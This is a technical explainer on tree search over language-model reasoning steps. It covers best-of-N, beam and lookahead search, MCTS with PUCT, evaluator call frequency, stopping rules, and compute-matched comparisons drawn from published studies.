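Writing a critique raised the score from 60.0 to 75.2, and averaging eight critiques raised it to 80.5. Most of the gain came from the written analysis, which reached 79.3 on its own with eight critiques. Running code added about one point. A search that uses this method must generate a page of text for every step it scores, or eight pages if it averages eight critiques. Most of the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so newer language models would probably do better as prompted judges.

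Overseers have reason to be cautious about treating a model's critique as an explanation of its score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studied evaluators that write a critique before choosing the better of two responses. They often chose correctly after an invalid critique, while their wrong choices almost always came with a flawed one. Training only on whether the choice is correct therefore rewards bad critiques whenever the choice happens to be right.

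One remedy is to train on the critique as well. *EnGRICH* (2026) rewards an evaluator for covering the key points in people's own critiques, as well as for agreeing with their choice. Removing the key-point reward lowered critique quality more than any other change tested, and it also lowered most benchmark scores. Training this way makes a good explanation more likely, but the explanation still may not be what produced the score.

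Written judgements can also be too coarse to guide a search. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that language models asked to grade responses one at a time often gave different responses the same grade, and did much better when they could compare responses side by side. If six candidate steps all receive a 7, the scores don't help the search program choose which to extend. GenPRM uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, which at least gives the program a finer scale for ranking them.

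## Running beam search and Monte Carlo tree search over steps

An evaluator scores partial solutions, and a search program uses the scores to choose which ones to extend. The program also controls how many alternatives to request at each point, how often to call the evaluator, and when to stop. These choices determine how much text the language model generates, how many times the evaluator runs, and how long the program spends waiting for one result before requesting the next.

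### Best-of-N

The simplest procedure, best-of-N, builds no tree. The language model writes $N$ complete solutions independently, the evaluator scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Because the solutions are independent, the model can write them in parallel.

A PRM scores every step, so the program needs a rule for turning a solution's step scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$ into one number. The usual rules take the last score, the minimum or the product. With these invented scores, each rule picks a different solution:

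| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.63** |

The product of the step scores tends to favour short solutions, because each extra step multiplies the total by at most 1. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the last step's score worked best for its PRM, which was trained on rollouts. The Qwen team later reached the same conclusion about rollout-trained PRMs. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the product instead, and other systems use the sum or the average.

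Best-of-N detects an early mistake only after the language model has written the rest of the solution. Sampling more solutions helps, but accuracy typically levels off beyond several hundred samples, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

### Beam search and lookahead search

Beam search uses the evaluator while the solutions are still unfinished. Let $B_1$ be the number of partial solutions the program keeps after each round and $B_2$ the number of next steps it requests from each. The version used by Snell and colleagues works like this:

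1. The language model writes $N = B_1 \times B_2$ first steps.
2. The evaluator scores each one.
3. The program keeps the best $B_1$ and drops the rest.
4. The language model writes $B_2$ next steps from each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to $N$.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions end, or for at most 40 rounds.

With $N = 16$ and $B_2 = 4$, the program keeps four partial solutions and requests four continuations of each. Each round adds one step to each of 16 candidates, so the language model generates about as much text as it would for 16 complete solutions. Snell and colleagues therefore count beam search with $N$ candidates as using the same amount of generation as best-of-$N$. But the program has to wait for scores after every step.

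In the pen problem (three pens cost £2, so how much do twelve cost?), suppose the evaluator gives 0.9 to "Twelve pens make four groups of three", 0.8 to "One pen costs about £0.67" and 0.3 to "Twelve pens cost 12 × £2 = £24". A beam search that keeps the two highest-scoring steps drops the £24 step and never generates its continuations. It can't return to a dropped step, so if the evaluator had mistakenly given 0.2 to the first step, the search would have lost its best start.

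In *Tree of Thoughts*, an early example of this kind of search that is now mainly of historical interest, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to both propose and rate steps. On Game24, each step was one equation, and the program kept the five best partial solutions after each of three rounds. It solved 74% of the games, or 45% when it kept only one partial solution, compared with 4% for a single written chain of reasoning. About 60% of the single chains failed at the first equation, which helps explain why early pruning worked so well on this task.

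Yao and colleagues also tried depth-first search. The program keeps taking the most promising step until it reaches an answer or a step's rating falls below a threshold, then goes back to the previous choice and tries the next candidate. This keeps fewer branches open at once, but if a step is wrongly rated below the threshold, the program still never explores the steps that would follow it.

Lookahead search is beam search with a different way of scoring steps. For each candidate step, the language model writes up to $k$ further steps without random sampling. The evaluator scores the extended text, and the program assigns that score to the original candidate. A step that seems fine by itself may lead to an obvious contradiction two lines later, and with lookahead the scored text can include that contradiction.

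The extra text makes the cost $N \times (k+1)$. A lookahead of three steps with 64 candidates costs as much as best-of-256.

Snell and colleagues describe lookahead search as MCTS with its random exploration removed. They argue that exploration mostly helps train a value function, and that a search with an already trained PRM should exploit its scores. But Kim and colleagues see an advantage in MCTS's ability to revisit paths that scored badly early on. The argument against exploration is strongest when the evaluator is accurate, because a search that never goes back can't recover a good first step that the evaluator scored too low.

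### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS keeps the whole tree and grows it by repeated passes. Each pass has four phases:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down the existing tree, using a formula to pick a branch at each point, until it reaches a leaf.
2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes next steps from the leaf, and the program adds them as new branches.
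3. **Evaluation.** The program obtains a value $v$ for the leaf or one of its new children, either by completing a solution from it (often called simulation) or by calling an evaluator.
4. **Backup.** The program carries $v$ back up to the root and updates every branch on the path.

To maintain AlphaZero's mean value $Q$ for each branch, the program stores the visit count $N$ and a total value $W$. The update is

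$$N \leftarrow N + 1, \qquad W \leftarrow W + v, \qquad Q = \frac{W}{N}.$$

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which did not involve training an evaluator. The same language model proposed steps, predicted the situation after each one, and helped to score them, for instance by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the predicted situation was the new arrangement. With a 33-billion-parameter model, RAP solved 64% of the Blocksworld problems on average, while a single chain of reasoning almost always failed.

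RAP selects branches with a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right].$$

$N(s)$ counts visits to the current state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and $w$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches with few visits and, taken literally, infinite for branches with none, so the search tries every branch once before trying any twice. AlphaZero's formula, PUCT, uses the policy's probabilities to avoid having to try every branch first.

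### Completing a rollout or scoring the leaf

The evaluation phase can take two forms. In classic MCTS, the language model completes the solution from the leaf, and the program backs up the result. AlphaZero skips the completion and uses its network to rate the leaf directly.

Feng and colleagues' plain MCTS backs up a value only after it reaches a finished answer, while their MCTS-α uses a value model to score the leaf. Their third variant, MCTS-Rollout, also scores leaves with the value model, despite its name. Many papers also call one pass of the search a "rollout", whether or not it completes a solution.

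A rollout can take much more compute than scoring the leaf with an evaluator. If solutions have ten steps and the leaf lies after the second, a rollout has to generate eight more steps, while scoring the leaf takes one evaluator call. A single rollout also gives a noisy estimate, because its result is either 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

However, a rollout can end in a ground-truth check. In code generation, for example, the search can run tests on the finished program and back up the result instead of a learned model's estimate. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) backs up environment feedback from complete rollouts. Without such a check, the search still relies on a learned model's estimate, though a complete solution may be easier to judge than a partial one.

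MCTS-α also commits to moves as AlphaZero does. After a number of passes from the current root, it samples a step with probability proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ favours the most visited step more strongly. That step becomes the new root, and the search can't go back past it. Chess requires this commitment because players can't take back moves, but written reasoning doesn't. MCTS-Rollout starts every pass from the original question, so it can always return to an earlier choice. On GSM8K, it used about 3,400 tokens per problem, compared with 561 for MCTS-α.

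Systems also differ in how they back up values. Averaging is standard, but Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that code-generation systems usually take the maximum. This makes sense because the search has no opponent and one working program is enough. Taking the maximum is safest when the values come from tests. With a learned evaluator, the largest overestimate reaches the root, as it does in alpha-beta search.

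Some systems add different scores together before backing them up the tree. The survey cites AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a PRM score and an ORM score. From the total alone, a reader can't tell whether a branch scored well because its steps looked correct or because it seemed likely to reach the answer.

### Choosing a branch with PUCT

PUCT stands for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". The program picks the branch with the highest value of

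$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+n}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability from the policy, $n$ is the number of earlier passes through this state, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It starts in proportion to the prior, shrinks each time the search visits the branch, and grows slowly while the search goes elsewhere.

Suppose a language model proposes steps A, B and C with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $c = 1$, and let unvisited steps have $Q = 0$. The first three visits to A return values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first visit to B returns 0.7.

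| Pass | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.500** | 0.300 | 0.200 | A | 0.4 |
| 2 | **0.754** | 0.424 | 0.283 | A | 0.2 |
| 3 | **0.589** | 0.520 | 0.346 | A | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.483 | **0.600** | 0.400 | B | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.513 | **1.035** | 0.447 | B | |

On the first pass, every value is 0, so the search chooses by the priors alone. By the fourth pass, A has a mean of $(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.233$ and a bonus of $0.5 \times \sqrt{4}/4 = 0.25$, for a total of 0.483. B's value is still 0, but its bonus is $0.3 \times \sqrt{4}/1 = 0.6$, so the search tries B. The result of 0.7 raises B's total well above the others, so the search chooses B again on the fifth pass.

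If the evaluator had wrongly scored B at 0.1, B's total on the fifth pass would be $0.1 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{5}/2 = 0.435$, and the search would return to A with 0.513. The bad score would redirect the search but not remove B from it. If A then returned 0.1 again and the first visit to C returned 0, B would have the highest score on the seventh pass, at 0.497. Beam search would have dropped B permanently. Revisiting B only helps if the evaluator gives a better score to the steps beneath it. If the evaluator underrates the whole branch, the new visits only add more scores that are too low.

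A larger constant $c$ makes the search try other branches sooner. With $c = 4$, it would already go to B on the third pass. Wei and colleagues give 1 to 4 as the usual range for mathematics. In Feng and colleagues' version, $c$ depends on the visit count and two other constants.

The PUCT bonus in *Policy of Thoughts* uses the square root of the total visits to the branches, without adding one, so it is zero for every branch on the first pass and the program needs another way to break the tie. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) replaces PUCT selection with Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving, which divides a fixed budget among the candidates and eliminates the weaker ones in rounds.

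A sampled sentence has no ready-made prior probability like those AlphaZero's network gives to legal moves. Hao and colleagues suggest using the language model's own probability for the text. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so an unadjusted prior strongly favours short steps over long ones.

### How large a step should be

Yao and colleagues give a sensible rule for choosing step size. A step should be small enough for the language model to produce varied and promising candidates, yet large enough for the evaluator to judge. A whole book is too large to write coherently in one go, and a single token usually gives too little information about where the solution is heading.

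*Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in choosing step length. Single-token steps allow detailed exploration and let the search use the language model's uncertainty about each token, but they require much more computation. Longer steps require less computation and are easier for people to interpret, though the evaluator can guide the search less often.

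Many current systems end a step at a blank line in the output. This is convenient, but it means that what counts as a step depends on formatting. One language model might put an entire calculation in one paragraph, while another spreads it over six.

Some systems treat a complete solution, rather than a single step, as one node. Wei and colleagues mention LLaMA-Berry, in which each branch is a critique followed by a rewrite. The resulting tree shows drafts of the whole solution, but not the alternatives the system considered at each step of an argument.

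### How many steps to sample

A wider tree is more likely to contain a required step. If the language model generates that step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of $w$ independent samples contains it is $1 - 0.95^w$, which is 26% for 6 samples, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. If the program fixes the candidates after sampling them, as Feng and colleagues' does, more passes over the same tree won't add a missing step, so the program has to sample again or start a new tree.

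Tree width matters most when a problem depends on getting the early steps right, as Game24 does. On GSM8K, increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 10 left MCTS-α's accuracy at about 52% but raised the number of tokens it generated per problem from 561 to 824. MCTS-Rollout did worse with the wider tree because more searches reached the limit of 51,200 tokens without finding an answer.

Feng and colleagues set the width by trial and error. To use less compute, they suggest first sampling some complete solutions and checking how much they vary. If nearly all the samples begin the same way, asking for more candidates will mostly produce repetitions.

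### How often to call the evaluator

Scoring every step may be wasteful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that more than half of a PRM's scores changed by less than 1% of the score range over two steps. Their Variable Granularity Search calls the evaluator only once every $g$ steps.

Each cycle starts with $B_1 \times B_2$ candidates. The evaluator scores them, and the program keeps the best $B_1$. The language model extends each of these by $g-1$ steps without branching or evaluation, then writes $B_2$ alternatives for the next step. Setting $g = 1$ gives ordinary beam search. Chen and colleagues equate $g = L$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a full solution, with best-of-N.

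The estimated cost in arithmetic operations is

$$C = 2B_1\,\frac{L}{g}\,\big[\,T\,(g-1+B_2)\,P_g + \alpha B_2 P_v\,\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens per step, $P_g$ and $P_v$ are the sizes of the language model and the evaluator in parameters, and $\alpha$ depends on the type of evaluator. The first part in the brackets is writing and the second is scoring.

With $B_2 = 4$, ordinary beam search generates four steps for each step a surviving solution advances. This falls to 2.5 for $g = 2$ and 2 for $g = 3$, while evaluator calls per step fall from four to two and then 1.3. In Chen and colleagues' tests, most of the saving came from generating less text, because the program prunes candidates before writing the long extensions.

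They tested the method on 500 problems from MATH, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and a PRM with 1.5 billion. For each difficulty level and budget, they chose the value of $g$ that gave the highest accuracy on 250 other problems. The table gives accuracy, with relative compute in brackets.

| Solutions per problem | Beam search | Best-of-N | Variable Granularity Search |
|---|---|---|---|
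| 64 | 87.0% (12,010) | 87.6% (11,952) | 90.1% (6,145) |
| 128 | 89.3% (24,021) | 87.4% (23,904) | 90.1% (12,290) |
| 256 | 88.8% (48,042) | 87.2% (47,808) | 90.4% (28,189) |

The saving in compute is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Another baseline, Diverse Verifier Tree Search, which splits the beam into separate subtrees, scored between 89.2% and 89.7% with the same compute as beam search. Variable Granularity Search beat it by less than one percentage point, or at most five problems out of 500. The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from a version that chose $g$ using the test problems. Even the fairer version relied on MATH's difficulty labels, which a new problem from a user wouldn't have.

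The best interval depended on the language model. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained for mathematics, reached its highest accuracy on MATH with $g = 3$, about 4% above its accuracy with $g = 1$. A smaller general-purpose model did best with a check after every step. That makes sense if a stronger model can write several sound steps in a row.

The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks. But on AIME, a much harder competition, less frequent checks tended to work better when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on AIME, or that the PRM's step scores may be less reliable there, which would make frequent checks less useful.

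Chen and colleagues left out evaluators that write a critique before scoring. For those, $\alpha$ is much larger, so calling them less often should save more compute. But with $g = 3$, anyone reading the tree will find no score for two of every three steps.

Better engineering can instead make each call faster. Feng and colleagues' separate value model reprocessed the whole text each time it scored a node's candidates, which took about one second for 20 sentences. A value model that shared a network with the policy could reuse stored calculations and took 0.12 seconds. However, the shared model broke the rules of Game24 more often, usually by writing more than the four steps allowed.

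### Duplicate branches and parallel passes

A language model often produces duplicates when it samples several next steps. Feng and colleagues' program removes exact duplicates. Tree of Thoughts uses a single prompt to generate all the candidates when the steps are short, so that the model has the earlier candidates in its context as it writes each new one.

Paraphrases are harder to detect. "Twelve pens make four groups of three" and "Divide the twelve pens into threes, which gives four groups" are the same step, but the program stores them as different branches. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the standard formula treats nodes as independent, even when neighbouring steps are related in meaning. So a low score for one wording doesn't stop the search from exploring the other.

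Duplicates can also distort the final choice. If two wordings of one idea get 30 visits each and a different idea gets 40, a program that picks the most visited branch chooses the second idea, even though the first received 60 visits in total. Someone reading the tree could make the same mistake, and could also mistake three wordings of one approach for three approaches. Raising the sampling temperature makes the candidates more varied but can produce more bad steps.

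Parallel passes create another kind of duplication. MCTS normally finishes one pass before starting the next, because each choice depends on the results so far. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, MCTS with 12 passes generated fewer tokens than beam search with 8 beams but took longer, because its passes ran one after another. MCTS-α was also slower in Feng and colleagues' unoptimised prototype, taking 0.41 seconds per GSM8K problem to generate 561 tokens, while ten independent solutions took 0.37 seconds to generate about 1,000.

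Running several passes at once saves time, but they may all choose the same branch because none has returned a result yet. Kim and colleagues solve this by adding unfinished passes to the visit counts in PUCT. In the example above, if a second pass starts before the first has returned from A, then A counts as visited once. A's score is then $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}/2 = 0.354$ and B's is $0.3 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.424$, so the second pass goes to B.

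### When to stop

The plainest stopping rule is a fixed budget of passes, tokens or finished answers. Wei and colleagues' survey lists typical settings for MCTS on different kinds of task:

| Task | Source of the scores | Backup | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | PRM, preference model or self-refinement | Average or sum | $c$ of 1 to 4, 16–128 passes, depth 8–20 |
| Code | Running the program | Maximum | 16–64 passes, 5–50 samples |
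| Questions answered from documents | PRM and ORM together | Minimum | 3–10 documents retrieved, depth 3–5 |
| Agents acting in an environment | Success plus intermediate rewards | Maximum of averages | 20–50 passes, high $c$ |

These budgets are much smaller than AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move. With six candidates at each step, a tree has 216 possible paths after three steps, so most branches get one visit or none. Averaging over many simulations steadies AlphaZero's value estimates, but it does little here because each branch has so few evaluations.

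A search can also stop early when it finds a finished solution that scores above a threshold. Kim and colleagues call this positive early exit. It makes the search faster on easy problems, but on a hard problem the search may never find such a solution and will then use its whole budget.

They therefore added a negative early exit, which stops the search once every leaf scores below the threshold. When the program multiplies step scores between 0 and 1, this never misses a solution that would have passed, because adding steps can't raise the product. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and a partial solution has step scores of 0.6 and 0.4, its product is 0.24, and no further steps can raise it to 0.3. The same is true if the program uses the minimum step score, but not if it uses the last score or the average, because later steps can raise either one.

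This strict condition ended only about 5% of searches on the MATH problems. Kim and colleagues relaxed it by ignoring branches with a low score at the first step, since these rarely recovered. The relaxed rule does not guarantee that a stopped search would have failed. Even the strict rule guarantees only that no solution would have passed the evaluator, which may have scored a correct line of reasoning too low.

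Together with adaptive parallel passes, these exits cut 99th-percentile latency by up to a factor of 2.83 compared with serial MCTS, and the researchers report no loss of accuracy. Their system runs on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and combines a PRM with AlphaZero-style PUCT. More general open code includes LLM Reasoners, a library in which Hao and colleagues released their methods, and x1, a framework from Besta and colleagues in which users can swap the search method and the models separately.

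### Choosing the final answer

A search may end with several finished solutions. The program can then return the solution with the highest score, take a majority vote over the answers, or return the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Snell and colleagues use the last method, which they call weighted best-of-N, for both beam search and independent samples.

Suppose six solutions to the pen problem remain. One gives £24 and scores 0.9, two give £8 and score 0.6 and 0.5, and three give £8.04 and score 0.2 each. Taking the highest-scoring solution gives £24, and a majority vote gives £8.04. Adding the scores for each answer gives £8, with a total of 1.1 against 0.9 for £24. A single overrated solution can determine the result under the first rule, but it has less influence when the program adds the scores of solutions that share an answer.

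MCTS can also use the statistics in the tree to choose a final path. Hao and colleagues describe following the highest $Q$ from the root downwards, taking the most visited leaf, and taking the path from the pass with the highest reward. They found that the last often gave the best results. AlphaZero instead plays the most visited move, which is based on many evaluations. Picking the single best pass depends much more on one path's scores being right.

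The method for choosing the final answer affects how easily a reader can explain the result. If the program follows the most visited branches, the reader can trace the answer back through their visit counts and mean values. If it adds scores across solutions, no single branch accounts for the answer, so the reader has to check every solution that reached it, and those solutions may contradict one another in their reasoning.

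## Testing search against independent sampling at equal cost

Suppose a problem takes six steps, a language model has a 1 in 5 chance of writing the right one each time, and any wrong step ruins the solution. A complete solution then succeeds with probability $0.2^6$, or once in 15,625 attempts on average. If an evaluator could recognise the right step every time, a search program could sample each step until one passed, which would take about five samples per step, or 30 in total. Independent sampling would take nearly 94,000 steps to produce one right solution, and would still require an evaluator to find it among thousands of wrong ones.

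Search saves much less on easy problems. If the language model gets each step right nine times in ten, 53% of complete solutions succeed. Independent sampling takes about 11 steps on average, and search takes about 7.

An imperfect evaluator also reduces search's advantage over independent sampling. If it ranks a wrong step above the right one 10% of the time, and the program can't go back, the program stays on the right path through all six choices only 53% of the time.

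### What the beam-search theorems prove

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove results of this kind for beam search over single tokens. They measure a problem's difficulty by how unlikely the language model is to write the best answer:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^* \mid x, s_{t-1}^*)}, \qquad \bar{C} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} C_t .$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $a_t^*$ is token $t$ of the best answer, $s_{t-1}^*$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $L$ is the answer's length. In the six-step example, every $C_t$ is 5 and $\bar{C}$ is 15,625. Existing guarantees for best-of-N depend on $\bar{C}$, so the number of samples they require can grow exponentially with length. For beam search, the number of samples needed to keep the best answer depends on the largest $C_t$, $C_{\max}$, and grows only polynomially with length.

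The beam search in these theorems keeps the $b$ partial answers with the highest estimated likelihood, without using a PRM. To estimate likelihood, it samples $N$ next tokens for each partial answer and estimates each token's probability from how often it appeared. Once the answers are finished, a reward model chooses among them.

A very rare token that happens to appear once in $N$ samples gets an estimated probability of $1/N$, which may be far too high. Enough of these tokens can push the best answer out of the beam. He et al. construct a problem on which ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time if $N$ is at most $C^2/16$, which is 625 samples when every $C_t$ is 100.

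Their remedy is to discard tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. The chance of losing the best answer is then at most

$$L\exp\!\left(-\frac{N}{2C_{\max}L^2}\right) + \frac{2C_{\max}}{b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa^2 N}{48\,C_{\max}}\right),$$

provided $N$ is large enough to begin with. The first term is the risk that the threshold removes a right token, and the second is the risk that pruning drops the right partial answer. Both shrink exponentially as $N$ grows. The threshold in the theorem depends on the right token's true probability, which the program doesn't know. A practical version discards any token that appears less than 30% as often as the most frequent one.

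The constant $\kappa$ comes from an assumption called prefix competitiveness. It requires that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer be more likely than any other beginning, by an average of at least $\kappa$ in log-probability per token. Without this assumption, a beam of width one loses the best answer at least three times in four on some problems, however many samples the program draws.

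This is a strong assumption. When two beginnings of an answer differ only in their last token, it requires the right token to be the more likely one, so the right token must be the language model's most likely choice at every point. The theorems concern a program that can only sample from the model. A program that could read the model's probabilities would find the best answer without search, by always taking the most likely token.

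The reward model also has to identify the best answer if it survives the search. He and colleagues bound the loss from errors at this stage by $\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + 2\sqrt{\bar{C}\,\epsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the best answer and $\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is its typical error on the language model's answers. In the six-step example, the second term is $250\,\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the typical error is below 0.004. Taking more samples or widening the beam doesn't reduce the second term.

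The main experiments by He and colleagues use a simulated language model. Their filtered beam search had its largest lead when 1% of complete attempts succeeded, and a smaller lead when 30% did. This matches the arithmetic above, but a PRM should be most useful on problems where the right step is not the one the model is most likely to generate, and the theorems don't cover those problems.

### What counts as equal cost

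When a tree search beats a single chain of reasoning, the gain may come from the extra text it generates or the evaluator it uses, rather than from the search itself. A fair test therefore gives independent sampling the same language model, evaluator and budget as the search.

Majority voting shows how much extra sampling helps without an evaluator. Best-of-N adds the evaluator but applies it only to finished solutions. Any gain from search over best-of-N is the benefit of scoring unfinished solutions.

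The budget has to include text that the search discards. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), beam search generated 210 million tokens to return solutions totalling 9 million, while MCTS generated 894 million to return 7 million. Counting only the returned solutions would make MCTS appear to use fewer tokens than beam search. Feng and colleagues criticise earlier work on Tree of Thoughts and RAP for a similar mistake, comparing methods by the number of finished answers.

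Token counts exclude the compute used by the evaluator. Best-of-N can score each solution once at the end, whereas tree search needs scores throughout. On Game24, Feng and colleagues' unoptimised MCTS-α generated about half as many tokens as sampling ten independent solutions, but took 0.45 seconds per problem compared with 0.29.

### Five tasks at similar token counts

Feng and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing several search methods on five tasks. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for three reasoning tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics), Game24, and PrOntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They used the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 for chess endgames and a text-writing task.

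The table gives accuracy for the reasoning tasks, the win rate for chess and a reward model's score for writing. The brackets show the average number of tokens generated per problem, or the number of times the language model ran in the writing task. Greedy value search takes the highest-valued step each time and never backtracks.

| Task | Single chain | Sampling, no evaluator | Sampling with selection | Greedy value search | MCTS-α | MCTS-Rollout |
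|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98) | 46.8% (500) | 52.3% (500) | 52.5% (485) | 51.9% (561) | 47.8% (3,400) |
| Game24 | 12.7% (76) | 14.6% (684) | 50.6% (684) | 64.8% (369) | 63.3% (412) | 71.3% (670) |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8% (92) | 61.1% (273) | 83.2% (273) | 94.4% (126) | 99.4% (190) | 96.9% (210) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% (37) | 9.8% (782) | 73.8% (782) | 67.8% (402) | 96.9% (797) | 98.8% (615) |
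| Writing | 0.32 (58) | −0.25 (580) | 1.52 (580) | −1.30 (62) | 2.22 (186) | 1.93 (809) |

For the reasoning tasks, the two sampling columns show the results of a majority vote and of a vote weighted by an outcome reward model. For chess and writing, they show the average and the best result among the samples.

Search barely helped on GSM8K. Greedy value search beat the weighted vote by 0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,300, while its own accuracy varied by 1.3 points between runs. Both MCTS methods did slightly worse than the weighted vote. With ten samples, at about 1,000 tokens per problem, the weighted vote reached 56.4%, higher than any single search in the table.

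Search clearly beat independent sampling on Game24 and PrOntoQA. On Game24, greedy value search beat the weighted vote by 14 points with about half the tokens. Feng and colleagues emphasise the advantage of AlphaZero-style search on deep trees, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because a Game24 tree has only four levels. As in the six-step example, a wrong first step usually ruins the rest, so pruning early helps.

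Apart from those two puzzles, the largest gain over a single chain came in chess. The positions had only two kings and a queen, and the opponent was Stockfish limited to an Elo rating of 1,200. MCTS-α won 96.9% of the games and MCTS-Rollout won 98.8%.

The sampling baseline was weak in this task, though. The model won only 9.8% of sampled games on average, compared with 58.1% when it always played its most likely move. An illegal move lost the game immediately, which probably explains much of the difference. The 73.8% figure is already based on the best result among the samples, so a better evaluator couldn't have raised it.

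Chess is also the task closest to AlphaZero's. The rules determine who wins, and the evaluator was a value model that other researchers had trained on these endgames with reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that the search method works with a small language model, but weaker evidence that it works for written reasoning.

### A higher reward is not always a better answer

Feng and colleagues call the writing task RLHF, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. The language model responded to synthetic instructions, and the search treated each token as a step. MCTS-α reached an average reward of 2.22, compared with 1.52 for the best sampled responses.

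The reward came from a preference model released by OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Feng and colleagues used it both to label the training data for their value model and to score the final responses. The higher score shows that search can find text this preference model rates highly, but not that people would prefer that text, since nobody checked the responses independently. The reported reward would also rise if the search exploited the preference model's errors.

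The result does provide evidence about search methods. Even by the preference model's scores, greedy value search, which follows the value model one token at a time, did much worse than a single response written without search (−1.30 versus 0.32). MCTS-α did much better than greedy search with the same value model by looking several tokens ahead and averaging the estimates.

### Changing the evaluator and training on the results

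Feng and colleagues also compared evaluators while keeping the search method and language model fixed. With Llama 2 proposing the steps, greedy search solved 64.8% of Game24 problems using the trained value model, 21.0% when a prompted GPT-3.5 rated the steps, and 9.2% when a prompted Llama 2 rated them. Without search, Llama 2 solved 12.7%. On GSM8K, search with the same three evaluators solved 52.5%, 45.8% and 37.4%, compared with 41.4% without search. Search with a poor evaluator can therefore be less accurate than generating a single solution without search.

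"AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training" also reports one round of its AlphaZero-style training loop on GSM8K. MCTS-α produced 78,700 distinct solutions to the training problems, and the language model learned from the 73.2% that were correct.

| GSM8K accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 41.4% | 47.9% |
| MCTS-α, new evaluators only | 51.9% | 53.2% |
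| MCTS-α, new language model only | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| MCTS-α, both new | 51.9% | 56.5% |

Most of the model's improvement when answering without search didn't require training on tree search results. Training on correct answers from ordinary sampling, with up to 100 samples per problem, reached 47.5%, 0.4 points lower than training on answers found by tree search. In the writing task, one round of training raised the reward without search from 0.39 to 1.87. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 2.53, but with many updates instead of one. A single round can't show whether the gains would keep growing as AlphaZero's did.

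### Small budgets and hard questions

Feng and colleagues compared methods at one or a few budgets. Snell and colleagues varied the budget up to 256 complete generations per problem, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and 500 questions from MATH. They tested beam search with several widths, lookahead search that generated one or three extra steps, and independent samples weighted by the same process reward model.

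Beam search did much better than independent sampling at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than independent sampling. Lookahead search generally did worst, probably because its extra steps use so much of the budget.

The researchers sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the language model solved them without help. On the two easiest levels, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-N didn't. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level, where the model rarely produced a correct solution for any evaluator to pick.

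Snell and colleagues attribute the decline on easy questions to search exploiting the PRM. An easy question needs little guidance, so a stronger search mainly finds solutions that the PRM scores too highly. For the hardest questions, they found that using compute to train a larger model helped more than using it for search.

These results suggest using a different method for each difficulty level. Doing so nearly beat best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example with 16 generations instead of 64. But the comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

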